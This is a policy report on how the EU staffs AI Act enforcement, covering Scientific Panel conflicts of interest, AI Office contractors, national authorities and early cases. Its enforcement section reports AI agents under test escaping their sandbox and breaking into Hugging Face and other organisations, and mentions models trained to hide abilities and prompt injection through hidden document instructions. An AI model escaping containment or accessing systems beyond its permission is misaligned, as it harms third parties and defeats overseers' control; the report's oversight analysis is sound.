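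ICCL expected the Commission to find enough independent experts easily, since the EU and its Member States fund many of the best academics. ICCL suggested that, if the Commission could not, experts with conflicts of interest could join the Advisory Forum instead. The Forum represents interested groups and has 174 members from civil society, academia and industry, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026).

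Zenner is less strict about industry ties. Many of the best researchers have had research grants, red-teaming contracts or policy work from industry, and he accepts this if enough other Panel members have no such ties and the Panel is impartial as a group.

ICCL's standard would be practical for a panel of lawyers and statisticians, but it is hard to apply to evaluators because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with the developers. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. If the Commission excluded everyone who had worked with developers, the Panel would be more independent but would know less about how developers test their models.

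The Panel's independence rules bar members from having a contract with a provider if it could affect their independence, but they do not expressly cover a contract between a provider and a member's employer. The declaration form does cover research support for the organisation a member belongs to, and the Commission must consider possible conflicts when it assigns a task. It could therefore allow someone whose employer works with Anthropic to stay on the Panel, but not assign them to a case against Anthropic. This seems a reasonable compromise, although it leaves the Commission with fewer people to choose from when it needs an expert on a particular company.

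Payments to an evaluator can cause trouble even when nobody has influenced its results. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test models, and had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know about OpenAI's role until December 2024. Epoch AI now advises the Commission on a different subject, loss of control, but the Commission should still know about any such arrangement before a company's lawyers find it.

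Some organisations also have several roles in EU enforcement. FAR.AI's co-founder Gleave sits on the Panel, which may have to judge evidence that his organisation produced under contract. Anderljung, a vice-chair for the Code, comes from GovAI, a subcontractor on the first lot. SaferAI campaigned for early use of the Commission's powers and now earns money from their use. When the Panel, a contractor and a campaign group agree, they may therefore not have reached their views independently. None of this is evidence of bias, and some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field.

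Donors can have interests in AI companies too. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funds much of Coefficient Giving's work, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Panel's declaration form covers research grants from any body with an interest in the field, so it should reveal some of these connections.

### Can the AI Office judge the work it buys?

A contractor might deliver 200 questions on virology and advise that a model scoring above a certain level needs stronger safeguards. Before the AI Office can rely on that advice, someone has to check whether the questions test what an attacker would need to know, and whether human experts answered them under the same conditions as the model. SecureBio's contract includes quality assurance and comparisons with human experts, but this means SecureBio is checking its own work.

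The office could ask another specialist for a second opinion, but few organisations are qualified to give one, and some already work on more than one lot. EquiStamp, for example, works on the weapons and loss-of-control lots.

AI Office staff could check a contractor's work without knowing as much as the contractor. They could take a small model whose weights are public, train it to hide an ability and see whether the contractor finds it. A few engineers could do this without a virologist. Staff could also rerun a sample of the contractor's tests, which would reveal simple errors such as a wrong setting. Neither method shows whether a risk threshold is in the right place. Both would also take time, and the office's small AI Safety unit oversees developers as well as contractors.

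Even a much larger office would have reason to use outsiders, because knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly. An engineer who leaves a developer for the Commission no longer sees the developer's unreleased models or hears how former colleagues tested for capabilities that were hard to elicit. After two years, some of her practical knowledge will be obsolete. Evaluators who work with several developers stay up to date, and the Commission can replace them when the technology changes. The office would also have little reason to employ a full-time specialist for every biological or nuclear question.

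This argument is strongest for rare specialisms and new testing methods. It is weaker for supervisory work that staff need to do all the time, such as reading a developer's test report or noticing a missing result. The contracts also include joint workshops and regular briefings, which would help the AI Office's own experts stay current if they have time to take part. The Commission should still have the private tests when the contracts end, around the end of 2028, but it will struggle to update them for new models without staff who understand how the contractors designed them.

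The contracts also include tests on request, so the Commission does not need a new tender when it suspects that a model is dangerous. A contractor could begin work while officials prepare interim measures, if it has no conflict of interest with the developer and its specialists are available.

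## What expertise do the Member States' authorities have?

The Commission can buy expertise it lacks, but six Member States have not yet decided which of their authorities would need any. ot.gr's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, listed them on 9 November 2026 as Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia. Ten others had made a provisional decision that still needed formal approval. Only 11 of the 27 had a final decision in place 15 months after the deadline of 2 August 2025.

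### How many countries have named an authority

| Date | Count | Source and what it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7 | ECO's *Portugal is not alone*: states that had appointed a regulator |
| March 2026 | 8 | Marcelin: single points of contact on the Commission's list |
| 17 June 2026 | 9, with 12 partly done and 6 unclear | Future of Life Institute: states that had designated both types of authority |
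| 9 November 2026 | 11, with 10 provisional and 6 without any | ot.gr: states with a final decision |

A single point of contact is the market surveillance authority that represents a Member State to the public and the rest of the EU. The count of eight was generous because it included Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, which the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked with an asterisk to show that the national decision was not yet final. But the list also left out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the Future of Life Institute counted as having designated their authorities by June.

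Some of these disagreements are hard to resolve. The institute cites a Hungarian government decree that makes a minister the market surveillance authority, yet Hungary is among the six countries without such an authority in the November count. The decree may have lapsed, or Hungary may not have notified the Commission properly.

Denmark passed a law in 2025 naming three market surveillance authorities, with the Agency for Digital Government as coordinator. But in August 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), the responsible ministry said it was still working on designating supervisors for the new transparency rules, such as the duty to label deepfakes. A bill to designate them had lapsed because of the March election. The 2025 law probably covers only the parts of the AI Act that applied at the time, so Denmark has authorities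 for only some of the rules.

### A missing authority is not a missing expert

Member States were also late in naming authorities for other digital laws, including some that require much less knowledge of AI. In April 2024 the Commission began infringement proceedings against six countries that had not appointed or empowered a coordinator for the Digital Services Act, Agence Europe reported. The Commission also began proceedings against 18 countries for the same reason under the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing, according to Agence Europe. Austria, Belgium and Slovakia were among the 18 and are now late again.

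The usual causes of delay are political. A government has to choose between ministries and regulators that may want the task or want to avoid it, and then get a law through parliament. Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, partly blames the EU for changing its AI rules in the meantime, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. She expects the necessary decisions at the start of the next parliament's term.

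The Commission acted about two months after the Digital Services Act's deadline, but in November 2026 Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, was still asking it to open formal proceedings over the AI Act. During the Omnibus negotiations, Germany had suggested that the EU extend the deadline for national supervisory structures or wait before starting such proceedings. Ireland wanted the idea considered further, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the Omnibus left the 2025 dates in Article 70 of the AI Act unchanged.

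A country can have AI experts without having designated all its authorities under the AI Act, or the reverse. Spain has a specialised AI agency with dozens of employees, but its designation of authorities was only partly complete in June 2026. Cyprus gave every role under the Act to its Commissioner of Communications, which meets the requirement to designate authorities but does not show whether anyone there can test an AI system.

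### Six countries compared

| Country | Authorities | Legal status | Staff working on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | AESIA, with sectoral regulators | agency operating; draft law pending in June 2026 | 35 in February 2026, with 50 planned by the end of the year |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) | draft law before parliament in June 2026 | no clear figure |
| France | many regulators, coordinated by the consumer protection authority | draft law pending in June 2026 | no clear figure |
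| Netherlands | ten regulators, two of them coordinating | draft law published in April 2026 | no clear figure |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies, with a national AI Office to coordinate them | designated in 2025; AI Office due by August 2026 | no clear figure |
| Czechia | telecommunications office (ČTÚ), with a standards office | legislation pending in September 2026 | 4 in ČTÚ's new department |

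The legal information comes mainly from the Future of Life Institute, and the staff figures from El País' *Alberto Gago, director de la Aesia* (2026) and Lupa.cz's *ČTÚ rozjíždí dohled nad umělou inteligencí, nové oddělení zahájilo provoz*. Neither staff figure separates technical employees from the rest, and there is no comparable AI budget for any of the six.

#### Spain

AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, is the best-documented national authority. It has 35 employees, about the same as the 36 Stan gave for the AI Safety unit in Brussels, but a much wider range of tasks. Its director, Alberto Gago, told El País that the team includes computer and telecommunications engineers as well as economists, sociologists, linguists and lawyers.

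Much of their work is advice and public education. AESIA had answered about 700 queries by February 2026 and more than 1,200 by July, according to La Opinión Coruña's *La Aesia respondió más de 1.200 consultas* (2026). It had also helped run a sandbox in which 12 companies received advice on bringing AI products to market, which led to 16 guides to the rules. The agency's advisory Ideas Lab has about thirty members from universities, business, trade unions and public bodies. Its first topics are the dignity of women, disinformation, children and jobs, according to El Español's *La AESIA impulsa en A Coruña su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026), so the lab does little to help AESIA evaluate models.

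Gago also said that AESIA had monitored thousands of systems and was sure that no prohibited AI was on the Spanish market. The agency relies on complaints, press reports, questions to providers and an automated sweep of different sectors. These methods can find a company that openly advertises a prohibited product, but are less likely to find one that manipulates its users in ways it does not document. Given these limits and the agency's staff of 35, Gago's certainty is difficult to justify.

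AESIA offers permanent contracts, which the Commission's technology specialists do not get, but it too hires slowly. It opened a competition for permanent staff on 25 March 2025 and published the names of those who had passed the exam on 24 October, according to AESIA's *Relación de personas aspirantes propuestos para excluir del proceso selectivo* (2026). Candidates then had 30 working days, after an extension, to prove their qualifications. According to AESIA's *Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión* (2026), Gago signed the list of successful candidates on 1 July 2026, 15 months after the competition opened.

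The ministry above AESIA covers the agency's spending from its own budget until AESIA has a budget approved by law, according to a notice in Spain's official gazette, BOE (2025). In August 2026 the government changed the limits on future spending so that AESIA could sign agreements and buy services, according to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026). Like the Commission, AESIA therefore expects to get part of what it needs from outside.

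#### Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland

Germany wants the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways, to be both its market surveillance authority and its notifying authority. The ministry's draft law dates from 11 September 2025, after the deadline, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The cabinet adopted a version in February 2026. Few of the agency's many employees work on AI, so its total headcount would be as misleading a measure of AI expertise as the AI Office's 145.

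The Dutch government proposes ten authorities, which the data protection authority and RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, would coordinate. This pairing makes sense for AI systems because the data protection authority knows how automated decisions affect people's rights and RDI is used to checking technical products. Under this arrangement, a single investigation may need experts from two or three organisations.

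Ireland has 15 market surveillance authorities. If each hired only one AI engineer to meet the staffing requirement in Article 70, Ireland would need 15 engineers, each working largely alone. Ireland's planned AI Office could instead employ a few specialists to serve all the authorities, but its coordinating role does not guarantee that it will have them.

Most countries face a version of this problem. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) examined 30 countries (the EU's 27 plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and found that 67% spread enforcement across existing regulators. Its database contains 41 market surveillance authorities. That must be an undercount if Ireland alone has 15, since it would leave only 26 for the other 29 countries.

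#### France

France plans to divide supervision by subject. Its data protection authority, CNIL, would check AI used in employment, while the consumer protection authority, DGCCRF, would coordinate the regulators and act as the point of contact. Bossi Malafosse (2025), in *AI Regulation*, reports that the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a government centre for digital regulation, would provide a "pool of shared technical expertise" for all of them. Parliament still had to approve the plan. With a shared pool, France would not need a specialist in every regulator, but a small pool would soon have a backlog.

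France also has INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and making it secure, which the government created in early 2025. It has no legal personality and is a partnership between ANSSI, PEReN, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. Its mission is closer to UK AISI's than to a market surveillance authority's. Because ANSSI and PEReN belong to both the institute and the planned pool, French regulators could have access to people who study advanced models without going through Brussels. It is unclear how many of those people have frontier experience, since each partner also has many other tasks.

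#### Czechia

ČTÚ opened its AI department on 1 September 2026 with a head and three specialists. The head, Anna Hroudová, previously managed digital policy at the country's main industry association. According to Lupa.cz, her colleagues have experience in law, technology and analysis. The department cannot use its supervisory powers until the Czech legislation passes, and it plans to add experts in stages. This is a reasonable start, since most of the rules apply later, but with a staff of four, one person's absence might leave the department without any technical knowledge.

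### The resource reports

Better figures should exist in the reports on resources that Article 70 requires from every Member State. According to the European Commission's text of the article, the Commission must pass these reports to the AI Board for discussion and possible recommendations.

The article does not require anyone to publish these reports, and none appears to be public. Many governments would have had little to report in 2025, because they had not yet named the authorities whose staff they were supposed to count. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules begin to apply. If they show a shortage, a recruitment competition as long as AESIA's would not finish before the rules apply.

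### Do national authorities need frontier expertise?

A national authority needs people who understand how GPAI models behave inside products, since many of the AI systems it supervises will run on one. Because it cannot investigate the models themselves, it does not need a team that can check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

Some national tasks come closer to frontier work, because national authorities still supervise a few kinds of AI system whose developer also built the underlying model. If such a developer sold an agent that helps run a power grid, the national authority would have to check whether an attacker could make the agent do something dangerous by hiding instructions in a document it reads. That takes much the same skill as red-teaming a frontier model. Italy may be well placed to do this, because it made its National Cybersecurity Agency the market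 surveillance authority.

The AI Office also consults national representatives on the AI Board before it evaluates a model. A representative who knows nothing about evaluations can comment on the legal basis, but can't tell if the planned tests would miss the problem. Few countries need their own evaluation laboratory for this, but one adviser who can understand a test plan would help.

### A recruitment tool built on a frontier model

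Suppose a company in Lyon sells a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The company sends each CV, with instructions on how to score it, through an API to a frontier model that an American developer trained. In 2028 a rejected applicant complains that the program favours people with traditional French names.

The Lyon company and the model's developer do not belong to the same group, so a national authority is responsible for the case. Under the French plan, that would be CNIL. If the applicant complains to the AI Office by mistake, the office can forward the complaint (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

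Market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission. But if a company scores applicants using a model it has no copy of, its source code might be a few pages of instructions and a formula that turns the model's answers into a score. CNIL, the French data protection authority, could read all of that code without learning why one applicant scores higher than another, because the difference arises inside the model.

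CNIL can still test the tool from the outside. It could write 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the program scores the CV with the traditional French name higher. An unbiased program should do so in about half of the pairs where the scores differ. If it did so in 300 of 500 pairs, or 60%, the result would be very unlikely to be chance, which would usually move the figure no more than about four or five percentage points from 50%. With only 50 pairs, 60% could easily be chance.

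An inspector also has to know that a language model may give the same CV a different score the next time, so CNIL would need to run each pair more than once, without counting the repetitions as new pairs. The developer may also have replaced the model since the applicant was rejected, in which case CNIL would be testing a different model.

Next, CNIL could remove the names before the CVs reach the model. If the gap disappears, the company can fix that problem without the developer's help. If similar gaps appear for schools or postcodes, the bias will be harder to fix. But the company is responsible for the tool it sells, wherever the bias comes from, so CNIL may be able to establish an infringement without examining the model.

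CNIL would need the AI Office for some questions. It might want to know which version of the model was running on the day of the rejection, whether the developer had found similar bias in its own tests, and what the developer had told companies that built on the model. Under Article 75, an authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can send the AI Office a reasoned request. It must first have made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. The AI Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

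If CNIL asked for "all information about bias", it would probably get a long document of little use, so it needs someone who can say which test results would settle the case. The AI Office needs someone who can obtain those results from the developer and explain them, so a shortage of experts there could delay a CNIL investigation.

If the developer withheld information it owed to companies building on its model, the Lyon company can complain directly to the Commission through a separate channel, which Help Net Security describes.

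CNIL could handle such a case with a data scientist who knows language models, a lawyer who knows discrimination law and some help from colleagues. None of them would need to have worked at a frontier developer. The difficulty is having enough of these people for every regulator and every case.

### Are the sharing arrangements in use?

The AI Act gives national authorities several ways to use experts they do not employ. Most are new or untested.

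Requests for model information under Article 75 concern investigations of high-risk systems. The rules for most of these systems do not apply until December 2027, so authorities have had little chance to use the procedure. The delay gives national authorities and the AI Office time to agree on what makes a request useful, if both can spare the staff.

Article 69 lets Member States call on the Scientific Panel's experts for help with enforcement, although they may have to pay for it. The Panel is too new for anyone to know how much help it can give. One week of an expert's time a year for each of the 27 countries would add up to about half a year's work for one person, which seems manageable, but a long investigation would take much more. The experts also know most about frontier models, whereas national authorities will often need someone who knows recruitment, insurance or medical devices.

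Union AI testing support structures, under Article 84, would suit national authorities better. The Commission must designate laboratories or institutes to test AI systems and give independent technical advice when authorities ask for it. A small country could then send a suspicious product to a shared laboratory. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it mentioned the Panel as scientific support but no testing structure, which suggests that none was ready.

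The AI Board has been meeting for longer, but its members have not always been regulators. According to Kroet, most countries sent ministry officials to its March 2025 meeting, and only Denmark, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Romania sent regulators. That was understandable because few countries had chosen a regulator at the time. Researchers whom Marcelin cites list collecting and sharing technical expertise among the Board's tasks.

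By its ninth meeting, on 17 September 2026, the Board was discussing enforcement priorities, recent AI incidents and cooperation on market surveillance. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, compares the agenda to the operating plan of a regulator with cases to handle. The agenda is weak evidence for that comparison, and it cannot show whether an inspector in a small authority now knows how to test a chatbot.

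The clearest example of sharing goes the other way, from a national authority to the EU. *Un faro para una IA al servicio de la ciudadanía* (2026), an opinion piece written on AESIA's behalf in La Nueva España, reports that the agency takes part in the AI Office's working groups and prepares technical tests for the EU's investigation of deepfakes and Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. The agency has an interest in presenting itself well, and the article gives no details of the tests. Still, it suggests that a national authority of a few dozen people can do technical work that is useful to the EU.

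National AI safety organisations such as INESIA could also cooperate more closely, which Uuk reports Virkkunen called for in autumn 2026. Few EU countries have such an organisation, so most would have to borrow experts from other countries.

### Has Brussels drained the national authorities?

The AI Office does not seem to have weakened national authorities much by taking their experts. Unlike those authorities, it had a legal reason to hire for frontier work, and in 2024 it asked national administrations to lend it 20 staff. But even if it got all 20, that would be less than one per Member State, and its known technical experts came mainly from the UK.

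The timing also counts against this explanation. When the AI Office recruited its first technology specialists in 2024, most countries had not chosen an AI authority, and even AESIA did not officially open until February 2025. Other public bodies, such as ANSSI, could have lost people to Brussels, but there is no sign that many did.

Zenner gave a simpler reason before the 2025 deadline. "Most member states are almost broke," he told a conference, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*. He said they were struggling to fund their data protection agencies and losing AI talent to companies that pay much more. He did not mention losses to the Commission. His description is sweeping, and governments may also have chosen to spend their money on something else. But his explanation fits the Czech department of four better than staff leaving for Brussels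 does.

National market surveillance authorities probably never had frontier AI expertise to lose. The AI Act then gave them little reason to acquire it, because it put the models under the Commission's supervision. Concentrating power in Brussels therefore means that countries don't create jobs for these experts, rather than that they lose experts they already have. Pakosta would prefer central EU oversight, the opposite conclusion from that of people who worry about a drain.

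A drain of staff from national authorities to the AI Office could still begin in 2027. The AI Office hopes to fill about 40 jobs that year, just as the authorities prepare for the high-risk rules. An engineer with two years' experience testing products at AESIA would be an attractive candidate and would meet the Commission's citizenship rule. If two people left an authority with 35 employees, it would lose 6% of its staff. If two left Hroudová's department, only she and one specialist would remain.

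## What has the shortage changed in practice?

By early December 2026, the Commission had held its powers over GPAI model providers for four months. It had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, but no formal proceedings, model evaluation or fine had become public. The shortage of experts is an obvious explanation, though not the only one. Three events from 2026 help show how much the shortage explains: the EU's long wait to test Anthropic's Mythos model, the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, and the AI Office's first requests for information.

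### The wait for Mythos

Governments had good reason to want early access to Claude Mythos Preview. By testing a model with such hacking abilities, a public body can find out which of its own networks are vulnerable before attackers get a similar model.

Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to a model some time before August 2026, but ENISA needed months of negotiations before it could test the model, according to an October AFP report published by Boursorama, *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. The US government had severely restricted the model's distribution abroad, and AFP's English version, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, links the delay to American export control orders. These orders were probably among the temporary restrictions that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer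 (2026), the Trump administration placed on Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their technology from US adversaries.

The start date of ENISA's tests does not seem to be public. It is also unclear whether the AI Office, which would have to act if Anthropic broke the AI Act, has tested Mythos itself.

At first, the EU could not compel Anthropic to provide information or access. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told Parliament that from August companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, access to models. The Commission can now demand access, but such a demand does not lift an American export ban. Anthropic might have to disobey either the Commission or the US government, or it could argue that a model it does not sell in the EU falls outside the Act. An anonymous EU official acknowledged to AFP that the same problem could arise again.

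UK AISI tested Mythos and published its evaluation, although it has no legal power to demand access to any model. Its experienced staff and Britain's security ties with the US may have helped it get access. This does not show that more experts would have got the EU access sooner, because the delay came after Anthropic had made its offer to ENISA. A lack of experts would matter more once ENISA had the model, since finding out what a model can do takes skill, but ENISA does not appear to have published any results.

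### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models when agents running on them escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three outside organisations during tests. In September, Google reported a similar case involving Gemini, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

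OpenAI's admission came 12 days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence". The Commission could not yet open a formal investigation, but it could have commented or asked questions informally.

Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the AI Act covers such an accident. The New York Times reported in September that the Act generally exempts testing before release. The exemption, as quoted by MLex (2026), covers "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear how it applies when a contained test turns into a real attack. Four MEPs, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained in September that the rules leave Europeans unprotected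 against such experiments.

The Commission rejects this criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AFP that it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The Commission also told Soares that developers' obligations apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run.

The Commission's case looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for OpenAI's unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol is on sale in Europe, as the Digital SME Alliance points out, so OpenAI has obligations for it whatever the other model's status. People familiar with the Commission's plans also suggested, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

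But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that using the powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions", because the Act is written as a law on products. No court has had to answer these questions, because the Commission has not yet made a decision on the incidents for a company to challenge. Lawyers who understand how developers test their models could help the Commission choose its strongest argument, but more machine-learning engineers would not resolve the legal uncertainty.

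The Commission also lacked information. It acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to report an incident from May, in which models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In November, Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic did report incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A larger AI Safety unit could ask developers better questions, but its staff in Brussels would still not see a test go wrong inside a company in San Francisco.

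### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is well placed to know because he is a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers. His date also fits Virkkunen's statement on 26 August, reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong because the press had reported the requests three days earlier. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives 1 September, the date of a public announcement.

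Sources also disagree about how many companies received which questions. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about 20 had received them on copyright and training data. Euractiv and Mondaq put the copyright group alone at more than 30. Virkkunen's numbers fit better with *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), which gives more than 30 as the total for the US, Europe and Asia.

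Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. She told Euractiv that other developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

The safety questions covered three subjects:

- security, including how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of;
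- external evaluation, including how much access outside testers get and what developers do with their recommendations;
- monitoring of how people use a model after its release.

Virkkunen made the point about containment in a speech to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, which *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises. It was an obvious thing to ask a month after the Hugging Face breach.

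The documents' title, "Simple request for information", may have caused confusion about whether companies had to answer. Companies don't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, according to Mondaq, but these requests concerned models, for which the Act has separate rules. Euractiv reports that companies must by law supply the information the Commission formally requests. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Replies were therefore compulsory, but a company could probably ignore the first request without being fined.

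Judging by the requests, the AI Office seems to understand the technology fairly well. They address model theft, weak external testing and poor monitoring, which are all serious problems. The office also sent developers guidance on how to conduct an external evaluation. Someone who knows evaluations must have written it, though it is unclear whether that was the office's own staff or a contractor. Even Mätzler, a lawyer on the companies' side, credits the office with having "done its homework".

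But the questions do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether they cover the details of how developers set up their tests or are only general requests for companies to describe their procedures. A competent policy officer could write the second kind without ever having tested a model.

### From questions to proceedings

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the article, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. This suggests that someone in the office had read them closely enough to see what was missing.

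The Commission followed up on 6 November by asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about monitoring is better evidence of expertise than the question about the number of incidents, because mainly people who follow the research would know about the problem.

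Whether there is a case at all could depend on the effects in Europe, because on Regnier's reading the Commission can act on an accident during testing only if the accident affects the internal market. An open letter that Uuk summarises claims that AI systems attacked European IT systems this year, but in November the Commission was still trying to establish what had happened.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Source |
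|---|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | European Commission |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information | Mätzler |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic | Euronews |
| 6 November | The AI Office asks both companies about the incidents | ECO |
| Early December | The Commission plans formal proceedings but has not opened them | Bloomberg |

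Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected proceedings against both companies in December, or in January if the decision was delayed. They said the Commission had also asked about the breaches in October, so there may have been two rounds of questions. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Proceedings would require more of the staff than the requests did. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that taking a model off the market achieves little if the developer can simply say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He would rather have regulators check whether developers keep their commitments under the Code of Practice, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Regulators could also require a developer to restrict its models' internet access until it has solved the problem.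 AI Office staff would then have to judge whether the restriction works and when it is safe to lift.

### Why has enforcement been slow?

The Commission could not compel access to Mythos before August or open a case in July because its powers had not yet started. That explains much less of what happened afterwards. The questions of 6 November came more than 15 weeks after OpenAI's admission, and the Commission had lacked its powers for less than two of those weeks. Even if it first asked about the incidents in October, most of the delay came after it could have acted.

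Some of that delay reflects a deliberate choice. Before the powers took effect, the European Commission described technical dialogues with developers as "a first tool of choice" and wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". This approach suits an office with few staff, because a cooperative developer helps explain its own model. But well-staffed regulators often start with dialogue too, so the preference alone is not evidence of a shortage.

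Political caution may also have played a part. The anonymous official told AFP that the EU may hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends on US technology. In July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act. That fine also shows that the Commission sometimes acts despite the risk of a dispute with Washington. News of the planned AI proceedings came about a month after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress, but the timing could be a coincidence, since officials also needed time to gather and read the companies' replies.

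The US government has had more influence over AI developers than the EU has, despite having less law to enforce. According to DW, OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The delay did not prevent the Hugging Face breach, but it suggests that a government has much more influence over developers based in its own country. The EU would not gain that advantage by hiring more experts.

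The evidence that the shortage itself is to blame consists mostly of people's judgement. Benifei told AFP that the AI Office's staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks, and Pandit wanted "far more people and technical expertise". Virkkunen came closest to an official acknowledgement when she said that models had become so advanced that evaluating them was increasingly difficult and took a high level of talent and expertise, as well as enough time. None of them described a test that the office had been unable to run or a misleading answer that it had accepted. Such a mistake would be hard to detect from outside, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that there have been none.

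The documented effects of the shortage are therefore limited. The AI Office had no Lead Scientific Adviser during the first year of the GPAI obligations, and the New York Times has linked the office's staffing to weaker enforcement. Officials also got late access to Mythos and learned of some incidents from the press, but a lack of experts was probably not the main cause of either problem.

The more serious effects are still predictions. In the open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain warn that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify what companies claim about their computing power and test results. The Commission's AI Safety unit has about 40 people, which may be too few to do this for every leading developer. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time,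 the same few specialists will probably have to work on both cases while supervising about eight other companies with highly advanced models.

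## How many experts would be enough, and how could the EU get them?

The number of experts needed depends on how much testing the EU wants its own staff to do. If officials only read developers' reports, fewer than ten technical specialists might be enough to keep up with the most advanced models. Testing every new model for every kind of systemic risk would take well over a hundred. Most proposed staffing targets are based on comparisons with other regulators, not on estimates of the work involved.

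### The staffing targets

Axel Voss, a German MEP who worked on the AI Act, wanted more than 200 people in the AI Office's two enforcement units by the end of 2025. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) noted that Virkkunen had promised 200 staff by the same date to enforce the Digital Services Act, and asked for the same ambition on AI. He also compared the AI Office with UK AISI, which had grown to over 150 people "and does not even have a law to implement". At the time, only about 30 of the AI Office's 85 employees were implementing the AI Act. By July 2026 the two units had 72 people, a little over a third of his target.

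According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030. He does not explain how Pour Demain calculated the number or whether it includes lawyers and outside contractors.

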